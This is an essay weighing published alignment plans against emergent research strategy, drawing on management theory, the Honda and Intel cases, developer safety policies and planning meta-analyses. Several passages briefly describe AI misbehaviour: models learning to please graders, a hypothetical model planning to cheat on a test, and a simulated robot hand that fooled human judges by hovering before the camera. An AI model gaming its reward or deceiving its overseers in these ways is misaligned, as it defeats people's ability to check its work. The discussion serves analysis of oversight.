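# Should AI Alignment Strategy Be a Published Plan or an Emerging Research Practice?

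## What counts as an alignment strategy

Alignment means making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (also called labs), disagree about how to do this. Some set out in advance which problems they must solve and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Others work on the problems they can see now and develop a strategy from the results. Most do some of both, and much of the disagreement is about how much of each to do.

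Alignment is difficult partly because developers train a modern model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. They train the model on a huge amount of text, then have it attempt tasks and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score only approximates what people want. A model that has learned to please the grader can score as well as one that has learned to do the job, and the two may look the same in every test the developer runs. People can often catch the difference while they can still check the work themselves. Once a system is more capable than its checkers, they need another method, and no developer has one that it can fully rely on.

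*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that misaligned AI agents with general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks, and that aligned ones would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that does what people want will do it for people with terrible aims. So alignment is only part of AI safety, although developers' documents about alignment usually cover misuse too.

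People ask developers for an alignment strategy mostly because developers make the choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the developer Anthropic, writes that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its makers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. On November 30, 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A company in that position can expect people to ask what it intends to do next. Marius Hobbhahn (2025), of the AI safety organisation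 Apollo Research, had already made that demand in *What's the short timeline plan?*, writing that models were becoming capable enough that "acting without a clear plan is irresponsible".

### Strategy as intention and as pattern

In ordinary speech, a strategy is a plan. The management scholars Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, define it more broadly as a pattern in what an organisation does over time, whether or not anyone intended it. This lets them compare what leaders intended with what happened.

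An organisation's intended strategy is what it says or believes it will do. Its realised strategy is the consistent pattern in what it actually did. The deliberate strategy is the part of the intended strategy that it carried out, and the unrealised strategy is the part that it did not. The emergent strategy is the part of the realised strategy that nobody intended beforehand.

A hypothetical team of six alignment researchers writes down four projects in January. One is to build an AI assistant that helps people check another model's answers, and the other three are attempts to infer a model's goals from its internal activity. Three researchers spend the year building the assistant, and it works. The other three researchers get nothing usable from the model's internals and give up in April. While looking for a bug, one of them reads the reasoning the model writes before it answers and finds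 a plan to cheat on a test. A colleague writes a script to search for more cases. By autumn, without anyone having decided on it, all three are working mainly on monitors for written reasoning.

The four January projects are the intended strategy. The assistant is deliberate strategy, the work on internal activity is unrealised strategy, and the monitoring is emergent strategy. The realised strategy is the assistant plus the monitoring. If the one researcher had read the model's reasoning for an afternoon and moved on, there would be no emergent strategy, because a single act is not a pattern. If the team puts monitoring into next January's document, it becomes part of next year's intended strategy.

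Oregon State University's *Intended and Realized Strategies*, a textbook chapter, reports Mintzberg's suggestion that organisations realise only 10 to 30 per cent of their intended strategy. The figure is hard to use because the chapter gives no method of counting. The invented team realised a quarter of its intentions if we count projects, but the surviving project took half of the year's labour.

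A purely deliberate strategy would require precise intentions that everyone in the organisation shared and that events never disrupted, while a purely emergent one would require consistent action without any intention behind it. Mintzberg and Waters expected to find few real cases of either, and they placed eight types between the two, ordered roughly from most deliberate to most emergent. The right-hand column gives invented examples.

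| Type | Where the pattern comes from | What it could look like at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders state precise intentions and enforce them with budgets and controls, in surroundings they can predict | Management funds a fixed series of safety milestones and staff work through them |
| Entrepreneurial | One leader follows a personal vision, often unwritten, and can change it quickly | A founder steers safety research from conversation to conversation |
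| Ideological | Members share a vision and hold to it from conviction, which makes it hard to change | Staff refuse certain training methods because of a common belief about safety |
| Umbrella | Leaders set boundaries or broad targets and others choose what to do within them | Management asks for "anything that detects deception" |
| Process | Leaders choose the people, structure and procedures and leave the content to others | A research head hires good people and runs a weekly review |
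| Unconnected | A unit with a lot of freedom follows its own pattern, without central intentions or against them | One group pursues a method that the rest of the company ignores |
| Consensus | Members adjust to one another until they converge, without central direction | Several groups drift towards the same monitoring tools |
| Imposed | An outside force dictates the pattern or removes the alternatives | A law requires certain tests before release |

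The order is only approximate. An unconnected strategy can be entirely deliberate for the group that pursues it but emergent for the company as a whole. An organisation can also adopt an imposed strategy as its own.

The umbrella and process types matter most for alignment, because in both the leaders intend the strategy to emerge. "We have no detailed plan" may describe a method that a research head chose carefully, or it may mean that nobody has thought about the matter, and an outsider will struggle to tell which. The Oregon State University chapter adds that emergence plays a larger part when an organisation's circumstances are less predictable. A postal service can plan in some detail, while an organisation that cannot forecast its circumstances can fix only a few principles. We would therefore expect alignment research to rely more on emergent strategy. But this is a generalisation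 about how organisations behave, and it doesn't show whether the approach works well for them.

### Four documents that people call plans

A developer asked for its alignment plan could answer with any of four quite different documents. They differ most in what it would take to break them.

A research plan sets out which problems a developer must solve, by what methods and in what order. OpenAI published one in 2022. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to try to build an aligned model, partly through "amplified oversight", which means helping people judge work they could not judge alone. The second is to monitor the system and restrict its access, to limit the harm if the first line fails. A developer keeps a research plan by putting people and computing power on the problems the plan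 named and reporting the results. It breaks the plan if it abandons a problem it had called essential without solving it or explaining why. Dropping a method that failed a fair test does not break the plan, because the research was meant to find out whether the method worked. A developer can also keep a research plan and still fail because the plan was wrong.

A conditional commitment is a developer's promise to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability, or else to delay. Developers put such promises in safety frameworks, their published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. For example, one commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require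 a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

A developer breaks a commitment of this kind if it carries on without the safeguards once the condition holds. It can also fail earlier, by checking poorly whether the condition holds. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities. The delay hardly matters, but weak testing could lead a developer to underestimate its model and wrongly believe that the condition has not been met. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

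A company may also rewrite a promise before it falls due. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, defends it but grants that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Whether a rewrite counts as a breach depends on whether the original promise included a promise not to change it.

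A roadmap is a list of dated goals that an organisation publishes and reports on. Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmap as "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will openly grade itself. One goal was to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal system for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reports on its *Previous goals* page that it finished in October 2026, after the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. This is a very clear case of keeping a goal, because the date and the test were fixed beforehand, although Anthropic did the grading.

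In a less clear case, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of a security project from May 15 to September 30 in May 2026, explaining that it had put the resources into more urgent security work. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them. That standard allows it to postpone a goal because priorities changed, but not because the work was going badly, and an outsider can't tell from the new date which reason applies.

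The last of the four documents, the after-the-fact risk report, covers models the developer has already built and comes closest to a record of realised strategy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists ways the argument could fail. The developer must publish such a report on schedule (every three to six months under Anthropic's policy) and tell the truth in it, including the parts that weaken the case. A late report, or one that omits something a reader needs to judge the risk, would be a breach. The policy also makes one promise about the future, that Anthropic will either maintain the safeguards a report describes or report noteworthy changes to them.

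### Writing a plan and publishing it

Having a plan and publishing it are separate choices, though much of the debate treats them as the same thing. Anthropic gives the full version of its roadmap to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight of the company. It publishes a redacted version, and says the redactions protect intellectual property and keep attackers from learning too much about its defences.

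Some of the planning in the same roadmap moved out of public view. One early goal was an internal report on how long Anthropic should keep customers' data, which affects how well it can detect misuse. The company finished the report in March 2026 and decided in May not to set a new public goal on the subject. It was still undertaking a major project in that area, and thought its internal processes would create enough pressure without a published date.

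A team can also publish its work without much planning. The invented team could release its monitoring tools, failed experiments and an account of the year's work without announcing what it would do next. Outsiders would learn a lot about its realised strategy but nothing about its intentions.

Some audiences fall between the staff and the public. Anthropic's policy provides for external reviewers who receive a risk report with few or no redactions, publish their own commentary and say whether they think the redactions in the public version were reasonable. Hobbhahn asked developers for detailed plans "minus secret information", so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them. The usefulness of such a plan would depend on how much of the important detail is secret, which only the developer knows.

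### What the two sides claim

The disagreement is about how much of an alignment strategy a developer should fix in advance, in how much detail, and how much of it to publish. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind declines to plan as far ahead as superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but this leaves room for detailed plans for the next few years. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations or safeguards future models will need, but it still publishes goals with target dates.

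People who favour published plans claim that they do several useful things, and each claim is open to test:

- Direction. Do researchers pick better problems because somebody has ranked them on paper? Hobbhahn found writing his own plan a good exercise in setting priorities, but that is a benefit of writing, which a private document might give as well.
- Criticism. Do outsiders find real mistakes in a published plan, and does the developer then change anything?
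- Forcing action. Anthropic hopes that public goals will act as a "forcing function", an arrangement that makes inaction costly or embarrassing, for work that needs many departments and can cut against commercial priorities. Would the company have done that work anyway?
- Outside checking. Can somebody without inside access tell a kept promise from a broken one? GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research group on AI governance, counts 11 other companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's and notes that these served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Does legal force make the checking any better?
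- Revision. Does a written plan help a developer notice that one of its assumptions has failed?

The claimed drawbacks of publishing a plan also need testing. The leader of Anthropic's rewrite felt that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety efforts. Written targets may keep researchers working on the problems a document names after other problems have become more pressing. GovAI would, on balance, rather have a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it will not follow in practice, which raises the question of how often published promises mislead the people who rely on them. Publication may help attackers or competitors. It may also lock an organisation into its plan after better ones appear, if admitting a change of mind in public is embarrassing enough. A developer that expects critics to quote its promises back at it may write vaguer ones.

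## How a strategy forms without a plan

The hypothetical alignment team began building monitors because one researcher found something useful while looking for a bug, and colleagues took up the idea. Most such discoveries lead nowhere. When one catches on in a larger organisation, a manager eventually notices that many people are doing the same thing and gives the work money, staff and a name. From then on it looks much like a planned strategy, and people who join later may assume it always was one.

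*The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, compares two ways for a public official to make policy. With the "root" method, the official lists every value at stake, considers every possible policy, and uses theory to pick the one that will best serve those values. Lindblom thought this impossible for all but simple problems, because citizens disagree about values and officials often can't say how much of one value they would give up for another until they face an actual choice. With the "branch" method, the official compares a few small changes to the present policy, picks one, and expects to choose again soon. Igor Ansoff, a leading advocate of formal planning, included the article in a collection, and the economist John Kay writes that it is the only piece in the book that people still widely cite.

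One advantage of the branch method is that people can agree on a step without agreeing on its purpose. At an AI developer, one researcher might want to monitor a model's written reasoning to catch misuse, and another to catch misaligned goals. They can build the monitor together without settling which matters more. The weakness is that someone who considers only small changes may never look at an excellent option that requires a large one.

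Lindblom's account of officials doesn't explain how a whole company comes to move in one direction. James Brian Quinn, in *Managing Strategic Change* (1980), drew on a study of how ten major corporations had made large strategic changes. Their executives typically began with a concern they could not yet state well. They talked it over, paid for small trials, waited for the results, and put off any formal commitment until they knew more and had allies inside the firm. Quinn called this logical incrementalism. It is much more purposeful than the word "muddling" suggests. Kippenberger (1998), in *Logical incrementalism*, stresses that successful managers actively guide events, step by step, towards a strategy they are conscious of.

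Scientists mostly have no such manager, yet their work fits together. Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, explains this with a giant jigsaw puzzle that several helpers must finish quickly. If the helpers split the pieces equally and work alone, few of the pieces will fit together. If each gets a full duplicate set, the team will do little better than its best member. They go fast only when they work in sight of one another, because each time one of them places a piece, the others can see what has become possible. Scientists do this by publishing results. They also judge work in adjacent fields, and these overlapping judgments add up to a common standard, which lets funders move money towards what Polanyi calls the "growing points" of science.

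Polanyi thought that any authority trying to direct all this from the centre would bring science practically to a standstill. One of his examples is at his own expense. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were on a BBC panel when somebody asked what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded. (The example cuts both ways, since it took a large, centrally directed programme to build the bomb.)

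The jigsaw comparison also makes coordination look easier than it is. A jigsaw has one solution and anybody can see whether a piece fits, whereas scientific opinion is sometimes wrong. Polanyi accepted that it may suppress original work for a time, but thought the risk worth taking because it also keeps out cranks. His argument is awkward for AI developers who would rather let a strategy emerge than publish a plan, because researchers in different companies can adjust to one another only if the companies publish their results, including the failures.

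### Honda in America

Business scholars have debated emergent strategy mostly through the case of Honda. Kay (2004), in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, calls Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market probably the best-known and most debated case in business strategy.

The first influential account came from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which the British government had hired to study the decline of Britain's motorcycle industry. Between 1968 and 1974 the British share of the American market fell from 11 per cent to 1 per cent, while Honda alone reached 43 per cent. BCG reported in 1975 that the Japanese makers had built up huge volumes of small motorcycles at home. High volume lowered the cost of each machine, which allowed lower prices, and these attracted more customers and raised volume further. The makers then did the same with larger motorcycles. Mair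 (1999), in *Learning from Japan?*, points out that BCG had no figures for Honda's costs and inferred them from its prices, and that it gave Honda's arrival in America only a few sentences. Business schools nevertheless turned the report into teaching cases in which Honda seems to have followed a clear and logical strategy from the start.

Richard Pascale, a management scholar, interviewed the people who had been there and published their story in 1984. Kihachiro Kawashima, the first head of American Honda, told him, "In truth, we had no strategy" beyond seeing whether they could sell something. Kawashima had a rough target of 10 per cent of American motorcycle imports. His superior in Japan, Takeo Fujisawa, authorised $1 million without probing the number.

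*Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016) gives the figures. The team reached Los Angeles in June 1959 with 300 motorcycles in four models. By the following spring, about 40 dealers were together selling 100 a month, mostly the larger ones. Then customers reported that these were leaking oil and their clutches were failing, because Americans rode them harder than Honda had designed them for, and Kawashima had to recall them. That left the Super Cub, a small 50cc model that head office had not expected to sell and that had interested few motorcycle dealers. His staff took it to sporting goods shops, hardware shops and lawnmower repairers, left a few for the owner to try, and came back some weeks later to talk business. In 1963 the director of sales persuaded Kawashima to run "You meet the nicest people on a Honda" instead of the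 advertising campaign he preferred. American Honda sold 1,315 motorcycles in 1960 and 227,600 in 1965.

Henry Mintzberg, who had coined the term "emergent strategy", made Honda his favourite example. He argued that a proper planning process would have eliminated the small motorcycle at the outset, and gave the result as "Learning 1, Planning 0". Michael Goold, who had co-written the BCG report, replied that BCG's job had been to advise a British industry close to bankruptcy, which could not afford to try things and see. Mintzberg answered that the industry had kept declining after the report, and that BCG had misled managers by implying that Honda got its strategy from clever analysis in an office. When Pascale returned to the case in 1996, he thought it mattered because it supported new and flexible forms of organisation. Richard Rumelt, who had written a teaching case from the BCG report,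 thought that neither side had proved its point, because BCG's data could not show that Honda had intended what it did, and Pascale's interviews could not rule out a coherent logic behind the expansion between 1960 and 1980.

Later research supports Rumelt. At about the time the large motorcycles were failing, the department store Montgomery Ward offered to sell 650 Super Cubs a year, roughly half of American Honda's total sales in 1960. A pure opportunist would have accepted, but Kawashima refused without consulting Fujisawa. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, who interviewed the last surviving member of the founding team, trace the refusal to what Kawashima had seen Fujisawa do in Japan. Fujisawa had dropped a profitable large customer rather than let it dictate Honda's production, and had sold through small bicycle shops instead of motorcycle dealers. They conclude that the decision was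 neither deliberate nor emergent, because Kawashima acted on a guess about what his superior would have wanted. That distinction may be finer than the case needs, but the refusal does show that Kawashima was improvising with habits he had learnt over nearly a decade.

Fujisawa had also committed Honda to a new factory that could mass-produce the Super Cub cheaply, and he wrote at the time of "growing into an international Honda". So Honda learned in America which motorcycle to sell and where to sell it, but it had already invested heavily in the capacity to make that motorcycle in enormous numbers. Without the factory, the discovery would have been worth much less.

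### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel's leaders had a strategy, but the company moved away from it before they did. Intel had made its name with DRAM, a type of memory chip, and its managers saw it as a memory company. Johnson, Whittington and Scholes report in *Exploring Strategy* that DRAM fell from 90 per cent of Intel's revenue to 5 per cent. The microprocessor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, started as a sideline for minor applications. Innovation Zen's *Strategy and Resource Allocation* (2006) notes that Intel did not consider personal computers as a possible use for it.

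Every month Intel's production managers met to divide factory capacity among the products, based on each product's expected sales and gross margin. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a wafer, the slice of silicon on which a factory makes chips, earns $500 as memory and $1,500 as microprocessors. The managers will give spare wafers to microprocessors as long as customers keep buying the chips. If competitors then push down the price of memory, the gap widens, and at the next meeting the managers move more wafers to microprocessors without needing an opinion about what sort of company Intel should be.

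Competitors did push down the price. Japanese firms ran more automated factories with tighter process control. Rumelt writes in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that they got fewer defective chips from each wafer, which lowered their cost per chip. In his memoir *Only the Paranoid Survive*, Andrew Grove recalls a conversation in 1985, when he was Intel's president and Gordon Moore was its chief executive. Grove asked Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said the new chief executive would get Intel out of memory chips, and Grove suggested that they do it themselves. By the time they got out, only one of Intel's eight chip factories was still making memory.

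Robert Burgelman, who reconstructed these events in *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation* (1991), treats the company as an ecology. Projects that fit the official strategy compete with projects that start outside it for money and capacity under the firm's internal rules. If those rules track conditions outside the firm, they can favour the right projects while the leaders still believe in the wrong ones. Leaders are still necessary, because production managers could starve the memory business but could not close it. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* calls top management's part "strategic recognition".

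The rule worked because margin was a fairly good measure of what Intel needed. An AI developer that divided its computing power among teams by expected revenue could change its strategy in the same way, with much worse results for alignment. Research on problems that will matter only for later, more capable models would lose a little computing power at each meeting, and the company could abandon it without anyone deciding to.

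### When the mechanism works

Honda and Intel both got quick, accurate feedback. Honda could tell when a clutch failed, and Intel's managers saw new figures every month. Alignment researchers often lack such feedback, because a model that has only learnt to do what the grader rewards can pass their tests. Colleagues will then copy the method that produced the model, and managers will fund it, for the same reasons that Honda's staff sold more Super Cubs. Letting a strategy emerge doesn't correct a bad measure, and can spread its effects through a whole organisation.

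The failures must also be small enough to survive. Honda risked $1 million and a recall, but it had a thriving business at home to fall back on if America went badly. Goold objected to trial and error because British manufacturers had no such fallback. An alignment team can usually recover from a failed experiment in the laboratory, but a failure to control a very capable system might leave nobody able to learn from it.

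Someone also has to recognise the pattern. Grove and Moore were exceptionally able and close to the business, yet they recognised it late. A manager can make the opposite mistake and fund a fashion, since researchers sometimes copy one another because a topic is popular rather than because the work is succeeding.

Even if all this holds, the case studies can't show how often the mechanism works, because scholars chose them after the success. Nobody writes teaching cases about exporters who arrived in Los Angeles without a plan and sold nothing. Mair complains that strategy theorists ignored even the several crises Honda itself had in fifty years. Retellings also exaggerate the stories. In some later versions, Honda brought Super Cubs to America only for its staff to ride, although Kawashima had told Pascale that they made up a quarter of the original stock.

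Another objection is that "emergent strategy" may just mean having no strategy, since any muddle that turns out well can be called emergent afterwards. Johnson warns in *Managing change* that managers who endorse logical incrementalism do not necessarily practice it, which is a problem for any theory that relies on what executives say about themselves.

Defenders can fairly reply that planners also choose their examples after the success. BCG read a strategy back into the history of a firm that had already won. Only a comparison across many firms, including those that failed, could show which approach does better. Mintzberg wanted managers to put themselves where the market could surprise them, and he denied that he was recommending random experiments. He had also conceded in 1987 that the pure grass-roots picture was overstated and that reality fell between it and the conventional one.

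The charge of having no strategy is harder to answer in general, but an outsider can test it for a particular team. A team whose strategy is really emerging should be able to list what it tried, what it dropped and why, and which work it assigned more people to as a result. If it has dropped nothing in two years, it probably isn't learning from its results.

### Training from human feedback

Training from human feedback, the most widely used alignment technique, spread in roughly this way. In this technique, people compare pairs of a model's outputs and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly.

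In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. In 2019 an OpenAI team tried it on GPT-2, an early language model, with mixed results. The version they trained to summarise articles mostly copied sentences from them. The next year OpenAI researchers trained a model whose summaries readers preferred to ones that people had written. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. It made the new models the default for its customers. Anthropic published similar work that spring. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with the same method, in November 2022, and training from human feedback soon became a standard stage in making a chatbot.

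This was a deliberate strategy for the researchers of 2017, since they were working on safety and meant to extend the method to harder tasks. The industry's strategy was largely emergent, as companies adopted the method one result at a time, increasingly because customers liked the product.

Conditions were good for working without a plan because comparisons were cheap and came back quickly, and mistakes did little damage. During the 2019 work, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned overnight, while the researchers were asleep, to write the most obscene text it could. The researchers then found and fixed the bug.

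But the feedback was only as reliable as the judgment of the people giving it. OpenAI had seen this as early as 2017, when a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learnt to hover between the object and the camera, which made it look to the people judging the video as if it was grasping the object.

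## What formal planning does to performance

A company that plans formally repeats a fixed cycle, usually once a year. Suppose the managers of a bus company set an objective of raising passenger trips from 20 million a year to 24 million within three years. They forecast 21 million if they change nothing, which leaves a gap of 3 million. They list options and estimate how many trips each would add. They choose express routes, which they expect to add 2 million, and cheaper evening fares, which they expect to add the other million. They write both into the budget, with a deadline and a person responsible for each. A year later they compare the results with the plan and begin again.

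Igor Ansoff, whose book *Corporate Strategy* (1965) popularized formal planning, described the procedure similarly. The planner measures the gap between the firm's position and its objectives, then looks for a strategy to close it. If a strategy closes only part of the gap, the planner keeps it provisionally and looks for another.

George, Walker and Monster (2019), in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, give several reasons why formal planning should improve performance. Studying the organisation and its surroundings together should produce a strategy that suits both. Comparing options systematically should work better than following a hunch, and concrete goals should make clear to employees which work matters most. *The Role of Information or The Information from Roles?* (2021) provides some direct evidence for the last of these. It pools 60 studies and finds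 that managers do their jobs better under certain planning processes, such as budgeting they take part in, because the processes make their roles clearer. Planning can also coordinate people. The bus company needs to hire drivers, print timetables and advertise the express routes at about the same time, and a shared plan is an obvious way to arrange that.

Yet Wolf and Floyd (2013), in *Strategic Planning Research*, cite a large survey in which only 11 per cent of managers were satisfied with what strategic planning had achieved.

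### Mintzberg's three charges

Henry Mintzberg thought that the fault lay in planning itself. He argued this at length in his book *The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning* (1994) and more briefly in an article drawn from it. *Rethinking Strategic Planning* (1994) defines planning narrowly, as a formal procedure that breaks strategy-making into steps and produces an integrated set of decisions. Managers who go to a mountain retreat to talk about the future are not planning in this sense.

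Mintzberg's first charge is that planners cannot predict. Ansoff had defined a firm's planning horizon as the period it could forecast to within about 20 per cent, and Mintzberg asked how any firm could know how long that period was. He cited the forecasting researcher Spiros Makridakis, who thought it practically impossible to forecast discontinuities such as new technologies. Makridakis had also concluded, with Robin Hogarth, that forecasts two or more years ahead were notoriously inaccurate. The bus company can probably forecast that ridership will dip every August, but it is much less likely to forecast the year in which half its passengers start working from home.

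The second charge is that planners are detached from the work. Head office sees totals and averages, which arrive late and leave out whatever nobody counted. Mintzberg's most extreme example is Passchendaele in 1917, where a quarter of a million British soldiers fell. The commanders had finished their plan before the rain came. By one account, no senior officer visited the battlefield in four months, and the army's chief of staff learned only afterwards that he had been ordering men to advance through a sea of mud. Mintzberg thought good strategists immerse themselves in such details and draw general lessons from them.

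The third charge is that a procedure cannot produce a synthesis, a new idea that pulls the pieces together. Planning diagrams have boxes for objectives, forecasts and budgets, but Mintzberg had never found one that explained how anyone thinks of the strategy. Similarly, the bus company's cycle compares express routes with evening fares, but someone had to think of express routes before the cycle could compare them.

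Mintzberg thought planners should still work out the consequences of an existing strategy, which he proposed calling "strategic programming". The hypothetical alignment team does this when it writes its monitoring work into next January's document.

### Ansoff's defence

Mintzberg made an earlier version of this criticism in 1990, when he attacked the idea that leaders should work out a strategy before acting on it. Ansoff replied in the *Strategic Management Journal* the next year. He remarked that, if Mintzberg was right, his own forty years of work had given managers useless solutions.

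He accepted that many organisations find their strategies by trial and error, and thought this reasonable where change is slow. But he argued that where change is fast, a firm that waits for a pattern to emerge from its experiments may be too late. Thinking first saves time because managers can rule out unworkable options without paying to try them, and can begin responding before the need is urgent. His main evidence was a study he and colleagues made of acquisitions by American manufacturers between 1946 and 1965. The firms that planned their acquisitions generally did better than those that bought companies as opportunities came up.

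Mintzberg answered that a firm in an unpredictable environment cannot state its strategy in advance, because it doesn't yet know what it will be dealing with. He cited Honda's arrival in America as evidence. He did not deny that organisations need some planned and some emergent strategy. *Reflecting on the Strategy Process*, which he later wrote with Joseph Lampel, concludes that the rival schools of strategy describe both different processes and parts of a single one.

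Neither man's evidence could settle much. Acquisitions are unusually well suited to planning, because the buyer can usually name the candidates and compare their accounts. Honda is only one firm, and its story is disputed. Mintzberg also pointed to General Electric, which in the early 1980s scrapped the best-known planning system in America. His other example was the planning and budgeting system that Robert McNamara brought to the US government, which the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky said had "failed everywhere and at all times". These were large and serious failures, but a critic of planning chose them as examples.

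### What the correlations show

A fairer test covers many organisations, including unremarkable ones. Researchers typically ask managers how formally their organisation plans, then compare the answers with the organisation's performance. They report a correlation, a number between -1 and 1 that is positive if organisations that plan more formally tend to perform better. A meta-analysis pools these results from many studies.

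Mintzberg wrote that all this research had never proved that planning improves performance. *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (Boyd, 1991), one of the reviews he cited, pooled 29 samples with 2,496 organisations and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance, along with extensive measurement problems. These results may not prove that planning works, but they give little reason to think it fails.

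Miller and Cardinal (1994) pooled 26 studies and concluded that, on average, planning has a positive effect on performance. According to Wolf and Floyd, the correlations in individual studies ranged from -0.31 to 0.75 for revenue growth and from -0.21 to 0.71 for profitability. Miller and Cardinal attributed this variation mainly to differences in the researchers' methods. Firms' characteristics and environments made little difference, though earlier writers had expected them to matter a great deal.

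George, Walker and Monster started from 919 articles that mentioned strategic planning and kept the 31 studies that measured its relationship with performance. These studies yielded 87 correlations, with an average of 0.229. Squaring that average shows that planning statistically accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in performance between organisations. If both planning and performance follow a bell curve, an organisation that plans more than the median has about a 57 per cent chance of performing better than the median, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

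That is a small advantage, though many managers would still want it. Some of it may not be real, because in most of the studies the same survey measured both planning and performance, and a manager who is pleased with the organisation may rate both highly. George, Walker and Monster estimated how much this matters. For formal planning in private American firms, with performance judged by whether the firm met its goals, their model predicts an effect of about 0.42 when one source supplies all the data and about 0.25 when the data come from several sources.

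Journals may also prefer to publish studies in which planning works. George, Walker and Monster ran two standard tests for this bias, and only one found a serious problem. An earlier meta-analysis of 39 studies and 5,223 firms, *Thirty-five years of strategic planning and firm performance research* (2006), compared the performance of firms that planned more with that of firms that planned less. Its attempt to correct for the bias cut the gap from about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out results are) to about a tenth. If the two groups are equal in size, this is like a correlation falling from 0.13 to 0.05.

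A correlation also does not show that planning improves performance. Profitable firms can afford planning departments, and firms in trouble may stop planning because everyone is busy with the trouble. Good managers may produce both good plans and good results without the plans causing the results. George, Walker and Monster write of planning's "impact", but they also ask for the experiments and before-and-after comparisons needed to establish one.

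They found that formal planning, with systematic analysis, explicit goals and written plans, had the strongest relationship with performance. The relationship was almost as strong for planning that weighed many alternatives, but significantly weaker for planning that involved many stakeholders. The benefit was largest for effectiveness, meaning whether an organisation achieves its goals, and close to nothing for efficiency. Public bodies gained about as much as private firms.

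George, Walker and Monster conclude that the criticisms of planning "seem to lack empirical grounding". The correlations are evidence against the claim that planning generally makes organisations too rigid to perform well, but they don't answer Mintzberg's third charge. A survey can find a written plan in a successful organisation without showing whether the planning cycle produced the strategy or only organised one that somebody already had. Mintzberg would expect planning to help when it organises an existing strategy.

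### New firms and unstable markets

If Mintzberg is right about prediction, planning should help least where the future is hardest to foresee. New firms are a natural test because they have no past sales to extrapolate from. Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa (2010), in *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?*, pooled studies of business planning in small firms and found that planning helped overall, but helped new firms less than established ones. The benefit also varied with the firm's cultural environment. The weaker result for new firms fits Mintzberg's argument, although new firms also lack the staff and routines that make a plan easy to carry out.

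Peter Brews and Michelle Hunt analysed the planning practices of 656 firms in 1999 to settle the argument between Ansoff and Mintzberg. They found that good planners both set out formal plans and changed them step by step, especially in unstable environments. Instability did not remove the need for formal planning or make its relationship with performance negative. Firms in unstable environments had better-developed planning abilities and plans that were easier to change. However, the relationship with performance appeared only in firms that had planned formally for at least four years. Perhaps firms need that long to learn how to plan, or perhaps those that planned badly gave up planning or went bankrupt before then.

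Brews and Purohit (2007), in *Strategic Planning in Unstable Environments*, surveyed 886 firms in several countries and found that firms plan more as their environment becomes less stable. The increase was strongest in generative planning, which is meant to produce new ideas, and transactive planning, which managers keep adjusting as they learn. That firms plan more in unstable environments doesn't mean the planning works.

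The largest of these meta-analyses, *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (2022), offers better support. It covers 183 samples, 84 of them new to this kind of review, and finds that planning has larger effects in organisations facing high environmental uncertainty than in those with more stable surroundings. Larger firms also benefit more than smaller ones. These findings depend on how researchers measured planning and performance, and they are hard to reconcile with Miller and Cardinal's finding that such differences hardly mattered. Still, they are a reason not to assume that uncertainty makes planning useless.

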